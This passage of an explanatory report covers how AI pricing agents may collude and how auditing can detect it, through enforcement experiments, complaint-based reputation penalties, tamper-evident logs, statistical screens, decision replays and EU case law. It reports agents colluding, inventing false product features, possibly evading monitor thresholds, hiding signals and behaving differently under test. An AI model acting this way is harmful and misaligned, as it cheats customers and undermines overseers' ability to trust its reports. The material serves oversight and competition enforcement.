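| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average grade for every combination of models, while the written rules had mixed effects:

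| Models | Change in average grade with written rules | Change in average grade with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Grok-4 Fast | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | −0.20 | −1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.67 | −0.86 |

The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Knowing about the penalties was therefore not enough to make the agents comply. In a market with two firms, each suspension also left the other firm with a monopoly.

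The results are strong evidence that enforcement changed what the agents produced, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The software penalised concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure success, and it sent firms notices to "diversify across commodities". If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, as high as when they divide the market, and each would earn $1,500, more than under competition. The monitor might detect that their output was unusually similar, but the grade would be 0, so the outcome measure would miss the collusion. The paper reports no average prices, and the fall in profit is partly due to the fines.

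The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices, which gave more specific advice than the written rules. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below the thresholds, and they have not yet tested three or more firms or agents that can talk to each other.

### Penalties based on complaints

A platform often cannot observe misconduct directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied sellers' agents that invent product features, such as calling an item waterproof when it is not. Even with an instruction to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the features that agents added under competitive pressure were false. The platform in the July study sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

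c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5 per cent, forgives the complaints that an honest seller would normally receive. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully.

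Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89 per cent when the researchers removed the allowance. The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but on its own it barely changed what the agents wrote. The agents became more honest when a fall in their reputation triggered a note telling them to reconsider their recent behaviour. When they had a lasting memory of the note, their rate of false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A platform would need sellers to accept such a note in their own agents.

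Yang and colleagues did not test colluding sellers, and complaints are poorly suited to catching them. A buyer eventually discovers that a jacket leaks, but a retailer paying €6 may never learn that competition would have brought the price down to €4. A cartel could also file false complaints to punish a member that cuts its price.

### Who should be able to verify a claim

Measures against fraud can make collusion easier. The retailer wants proof that A's quote is genuine, that A has enough vans and that it delivered the parcels. If B and C can check the same proof, A can show them that it kept to an agreed price. Laffont's survey distinguishes between information that colluding parties can verify and information they must take on trust. When they can verify it, they don't have to overcome their doubts about each other.

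A protocol should therefore decide separately for each claim who can check it.

| Claim | Who needs to verify it | What rivals could do with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Company's identity and market role | Customers, suppliers and the gateway | Little, since they usually know their competitors |
| Quote or payment mandate | The buyer, the seller and their banks | Confirm that a firm charged the agreed price |
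| Weekly sales | Auditors, and a hub that publishes totals | Calculate payments between firms above and below their quotas |
| Costs | A buyer whose contract depends on them | Decide who should win each order and how to share the profit |
| Spare capacity | A buyer, for its own order | Judge who could start or survive a price war |
| Pricing agent's instructions | An authority investigating the firm | Trust a promise to follow price rises |

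*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that digital signatures do not prove what authority an agent has or what policies it follows. Proof of an agent's authority would help its customers, but if firm A could prove to firm B that A's agent always matches a price rise, that proof would help the two firms collude.

A protocol can often let agents disclose less and still give the buyer what it needs. For example, A can prove that it has room for 900 parcels without revealing its total capacity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a credential that links an agent to a registered legal entity. The other party normally wouldn't learn who is behind the agent, but investigators could. A small shop could use something similar to prove it is a real customer while hiding its name from the firms bidding for its order, which would make it harder for those firms to divide up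 customers.

Signatures that only the intended recipient can verify would extend the same protection to quotes and delivery receipts. But A could still show B its bank statements, or let a shared accountant inspect its books. A quote that only the retailer can verify would also do little to help an authority prove what A charged, so the gateway would need to keep a signed copy that investigators, but not rivals, can read.

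## Audit logs and what they can prove

A signed copy of a quote can prove that A charged €6, but not how A arrived at that price. To find out, an investigator needs the messages A's agent received, the data it read and the instructions it followed. An audit log records such messages and decisions so that someone outside the exchange can check them later.

### What to record

The table sets out a possible log entry for A's quote of €4.20 to the retailer.

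| Field | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and whom they act for | A's pricing agent for A, buying agent for the retailer | Whether rivals were talking to each other |
| Full message | 900 parcels at €4.20 until Friday | Exactly what the other side learned |
| Times sent, received and read | 10:02, 10:02 and 10:03 on Tuesday | Whether a firm knew something before it set a price |
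| Schema version | Buyer and seller, version 3 | Which rules the gateway applied |
| Data behind the price | A's costs, a fuel index, the Monday index | Whether a rival's data reached the agent |
| Model, prompt and memory | A saved copy of each | What the agent would have done with other data |
| Refusals | B's planned price, rejected on Monday | Who tried to share what, and how the recipient reacted |

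The log should store each message in full, because a summary would lose any hidden signals. The software around the agent should record which data the agent opened, since a language model's own account of why it chose a price may be wrong. The log should also include undelivered messages, so that it shows an agent's failed attempts to share its plans.

Audit logs should include the agent's prompt, because ordinary business language can change what an agent does. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents running on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. The agents had divided the products between them after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but took five rounds to specialise even partly when it was about beating the competitor. Each test lasted only ten rounds, so the difference may be due to chance.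 Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose such prompts, though rivals should not see them.

### Making later changes detectable

A firm under investigation might alter its log. A hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length, makes this detectable. With a good one, such as SHA-256, finding two texts that give the same number is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

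hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function.

For example, a toy hash function could start from zero, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new quote in cents and keep the last three digits. Suppose A logs three quotes and gives the last hash, 250, to an outsider. If A later changes the first quote from €4.20 to €6, every hash changes and the last one no longer matches the outsider's copy.

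| Quote | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| €4.20, later changed to €6.00 | 420 | 600 |
| €4.60 | 400 | 660 |
| €4.50 | 250 | 070 |

With the toy function, A could easily find other quotes that end in 250, but with SHA-256 it could not. The outsider must still receive the latest hash regularly. Otherwise A could change an entry, recalculate all the later hashes and present a consistent chain. Even if A sends a hash every hour, it can still rewrite entries made since the last one.

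To check one entry in a chain, an auditor needs all the entries after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the log holds eight messages. The software hashes each message, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that message 3 is in the log, the operator shows the auditor that message, the hash of message 4, the combined hash of messages 1 and 2, and the combined hash of messages 5 to 8. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the one the operator handed over earlier. For a million messages the proof needs only 20 hashes, and the auditor reads none of the other messages.

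Hashes can reveal short messages. A quote in whole cents between €4 and €7 has only 301 possible values, so a rival that saw its hash could hash every value and find the match. The gateway should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. A's agent should not choose that number, because it could hide a signal in it.

A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed a log entry since the operator handed over the hash. It does not prove that the entries are true or that the log is complete. Company A's agent could give "fuel costs" as the reason for a price that it took from a message sent by company B's agent. If A's sales manager phoned B, or the two agents used another connection, the log would contain no trace of it.

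Comparing several logs closes some of these gaps. The retailer's log should contain every quote in A's, and the gateway can number its messages so that a missing one is easy to spot. But this works only if someone in the exchange has a reason to keep an honest record, and two colluding firms would both leave out the same message. A signed statement can help a little. Idowu and colleagues describe certificates in which bidders for public contracts declare that they have not consulted competitors. A certificate makes a firm easier to prosecute if a phone call with a competitor comes to light, though it does not prevent the call.

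### What agent software logs by default

Agent protocols leave most logging to the firms that use them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each A2A task carries a history, so much of the data needed for a log already exists. But Ghumare notes that the standard software for version 1.0 keeps tasks in memory by default, where a restart erases them. Developers have to add a database, and the tool for tracing requests across systems is an optional extra. When a request passes from one agent to another and then to a tool through MCP, each layer keeps a separate trace. An investigator would have to combine these traces to learn how a figure from B reached A's price.

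A2A's guidance for companies recommends that both sides log task and session identifiers and keep an audit trail of significant events. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that records the sequence of actions an agent takes. Of these features, it comes closest to recording the data behind a price, but it is meant to help developers diagnose faults, and because it is optional, a firm with something to hide could choose not to use it. AP2's signed mandates are stronger evidence, but only of what a buyer authorised.

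Rules for financial trading are stricter. In the EU, high-frequency trading firms must keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to the regulator on request. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that holding people responsible for failing to put safeguards on their agents would not be very different from these rules on logs and "kill switches".

### Who may read the log

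A log that rivals can read would be an excellent tool for policing a cartel. Like the accurate sales reports in the earlier example, it would let the firms distinguish a week without parcels from a secret price cut, and no firm could lie to the others about its quotes.

A tamper-evident log adds to the danger because it can let A prove to B that it kept to €6. A needs a Merkle proof for its own quote, and B needs to know the root. The gateway should therefore send roots only to an independent body and give A a receipt that only this body can check. A could then complain if its entry disappeared, but could not use the receipt to prove its quote to B.

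| Storage | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its own log | Trade secrets stay inside the firm | A colluding firm can leave out or delete entries |
| The platform keeps one log | It covers every message sent through the platform | The operator could leak the history of every firm's prices |
| The platform stores encrypted entries and an independent body holds the key | Neither can read the stored log alone | It costs more, and the two could conspire |

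An independent keyholder suits the delivery firms best, provided that the sellers neither appoint it nor control its pay. The arrangement protects the stored history but not live traffic, because the gateway still has to read each message to check its fields. Access could follow a few simple rules:

- A firm may read its own entries, and a customer may read the messages it sent and received.
- An authority may read entries for named firms and dates, using its normal legal powers.
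- Rivals may read nothing. If one of them sues, its outside lawyers may see relevant entries under a confidentiality order.
- The keyholder records every access.

The keyholder can answer some questions without disclosing the logged text. For example, if a court wants to know whether A's prompt mentions B, the keyholder can check the prompt and report only the answer.

Log retention periods should reflect how slowly cartels come to light. The European Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to act, and the copper tube cartel lasted 13 years. Messages between rivals and the data used to set prices should therefore stay in the log for at least five years. Customers' addresses are less useful to investigators and more sensitive, so the gateway could delete most of them soon after delivery.

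### Screening for collusion

An authority responsible for 142 delivery firms would have about 10,000 pairs to watch and could not read all their logs. A statistical screen picks out pairs that look suspicious, for example because their quotes barely move when fuel costs change or because they seem to take turns winning. Idowu and colleagues cite research on public tenders in which programs trained on cartel cases could tell collusive bids from competitive ones, and a program trained in one country also worked in others. Electricity regulators use screens to look for producers that hold back capacity together.

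Even an accurate screen raises many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent pairs collude, and the screen flags 95 per cent of the colluding pairs and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 95 colluding pairs and 198 honest ones, so only about a third of its 293 flags are correct.

| Colluding pairs out of 10,000 | Colluding pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
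|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | About 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |

Reducing false alarms improves these figures far more than catching more colluding pairs. With 100 colluding pairs, catching all of them would raise the share of correct flags only from 32 to 34 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. Running the screen more often flags more honest pairs. If its errors were independent from week to week, a weekly screen would flag about 65 per cent of honest pairs at least once a year.

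Applying a second, different screen with the same error rates to the 293 flagged pairs would leave about 94 flags, 96 per cent of them correct. This assumes that the two screens' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, since one jump in fuel prices could cause errors in both. Error rates measured on known cartels may also be too low, because undetected cartels could look different.

A flag therefore justifies opening a pair's log, but not fining the firms. Similarly, *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes screening as part of a wider set of evidence that does not replace legal and economic analysis.

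### Replaying a decision

Suppose the screen flags A and B because both raised their quotes from €4.60 to €6 on the same Monday. They may both have reacted to higher fuel prices, or they may have coordinated. The log shows the order of events. If both agents read the same fuel report at 9:00 and neither had heard from the other, a common cause is more likely. If A's agent had read B's message "we go to €6 on Monday" the Friday before, coordination is more likely, but A might have raised its price anyway.

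A controlled replay can test this. The investigator restores A's agent as it was on Monday morning, with the same model, prompt, memory and data, and then changes one input at a time.

| Change in the replay | Result that suggests an independent decision | Result that suggests coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Remove B's message | A still quotes €6 | A quotes less |
| Undo the rise in fuel costs | A quotes less | A still quotes €6 |
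| Make B appear to have quoted €5 | A quotes just enough to win | A drops to €4 for several weeks, then returns to €6 |

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the replays with and without B's message each need many runs. If A's agent quotes €6 in 80 of 100 replays with the message and in 30 of 100 without it, the message raised the chance of that quote by about 50 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 points. With only ten replays of each, the standard error would be 19 points.

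Replays have limits. If an outside company runs the model, it may have replaced or retired the version that A used. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. And if the two agents only watched each other's prices, a replay can show that A follows B but not that the firms agreed on anything, so it might reveal nothing illegal under US law.

Idowu and colleagues warn that tracing a collusive outcome to particular parts of a model or its training is extraordinarily difficult. But a case against firm A may need only evidence that its agent read firm B's message and that the message affected the agent's price. Firms can also test for this effect before they deploy an agent, and the CMA suggests stress-testing the wording of prompts and adding explicit bans on collusion.

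### Eturas and what a firm knew

*Eturas* (2016), reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, is the EU's leading case on what firms knew about a message in a shared computer system. Many Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through the same online booking system. At 12:20 on 27 August 2009, its administrator sent at least two of them a message saying that the system would cap online discounts at 3 per cent from 14:00 that day. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies and the system's owner had broken the law. Some agencies replied that they had never received or read the message.

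The EU's Court of Justice held that sending agencies a message about a discount cap does not by itself prove that they knew what it said. A national court may presume that they knew if other consistent evidence supports this, but each agency must have a realistic chance to show that it did not receive the message or did not look at it until later. If an agency did know, the court may presume that it took part in the coordination. The agency can rebut that presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or regularly gave discounts above the cap. The cap alone does not prove that an agency took part if it did not know about the message.

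For agents, this makes the time a message was read one of the most important fields in the log. An employee might leave a notice unopened for weeks, but a pricing agent may read every message within a second. *Eturas* does not settle whether a firm knows everything its agent has read. If courts decide that it does, firms will rarely be able to plead ignorance and will have a strong reason to filter messages before their agents read them.

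### Who is responsible for an agent

In February 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, started a thread called "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels". It drew hundreds of replies, many about practical matters such as how to stop members from defecting. In *The robots are coming*, McCormick and White (2026) advise readers to be skeptical of such posts because people can tell their agents what to write. A log that included prompts could have shown whether someone had done so here.

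The barristers McCormick and White think a firm could be liable if it told its agent to deal with other agents independently and let it make decisions such as pricing. Claimants might also argue that a firm or an AI supplier was at fault for not installing safeguards, and much would then depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. When agents communicate directly, Addleshaw Goddard regards liability for missing safeguards as novel but fairly easy to reconcile with existing case law. It doubts that current competition law would cover agents that learn to collude without communicating.

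The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that regulators hold the business using the technology responsible, not the supplier, and that the EU has no infringement decisions in this area yet. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) warns that a supplier could still be liable if it knowingly helped firms collude, for example by ignoring complaints. The supplier's own records could then become evidence against it.

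The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion from the French competition authority, expresses less concern. It describes the role of agents as still too narrow for cartels run by algorithms, because agents cannot yet negotiate or truly represent a buyer on their own. The risk could grow if agents came to set sellers' prices and negotiate for buyers, or if sellers relied on only a few different agents. The market is already concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 per cent of it worldwide in May 2026.

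The opinion is mostly about online shopping, and automated purchasing was not yet available in France when it was published, so it offers little reassurance about firms whose agents already quote to each other's customers. The authority recommends making full use of existing law before writing new rules, and it lists responsibility in disputes among the questions agents could raise.

### A message that refuses and reports

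*Eturas* suggests what a firm should do when it receives an improper message, and a protocol can automate much of it. Suppose B's agent sends "we go to €6 on Monday" to A's agent through a connection that the gateway does not control. A's software could respond as follows:

1. It holds the message back from the pricing agent or, if the agent has already read it, records when.
2. It sends B a fixed reply: "Rejected. This message contains a competitor's pricing plans. We set our prices independently."
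3. It logs the original message, the reply and A's quotes before and after.
4. It sends a sealed copy to the independent keyholder and alerts A's lawyers.
5. The lawyers decide whether to report B to the competition authority.

A's reply must explicitly refuse B's proposal. Ghumare advises agents to return the same error whether a task does not exist or the caller is not allowed to see it, so that the error does not help attackers. That is good security, but B could mistake a vague error for a technical fault, and a court might not accept the error as an objection. The reply should also leave A no choices, because A could use the wording of a refusal to signal that it accepts the proposal.

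If the message comes from a hub, A may not know which other firms received it. The travel agencies were in that position, and the Court said a clear objection to the system's administrator could be enough.

A refusal proves little if A then quotes €6 on Monday. If A had already planned the increase, a log entry from before B's message would help to prove it. If A's agent has read the message, A can restore the agent from a copy saved before the message arrived and let that copy set the price, which would be impossible with a human sales manager.

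The CMA also now offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays up to £250,000 to people who report cartels.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has logging requirements, but they would not cover most pricing agents. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A system counts as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has a listed use, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. The list includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not quoting prices for parcels, groceries or hotel rooms.

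A delivery firm's agent might still count as high-risk if it also assigned jobs to drivers based on their behaviour. Its logs would then exist to protect the drivers and might contain nothing about rivals' messages. Even for systems the Act covers, six months of logs is short for a cartel investigation, and the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

Suppliers of general-purpose AI models have a separate duty to keep technical documentation. According to DLA Piper, it must include their acceptable use policies. This documentation describes the model and doesn't cover the messages its users' agents send. For the agents of A, B and C, a duty to keep logs would have to come from the protocol's conditions of access, a contract with the retailer or a settlement with an authority.
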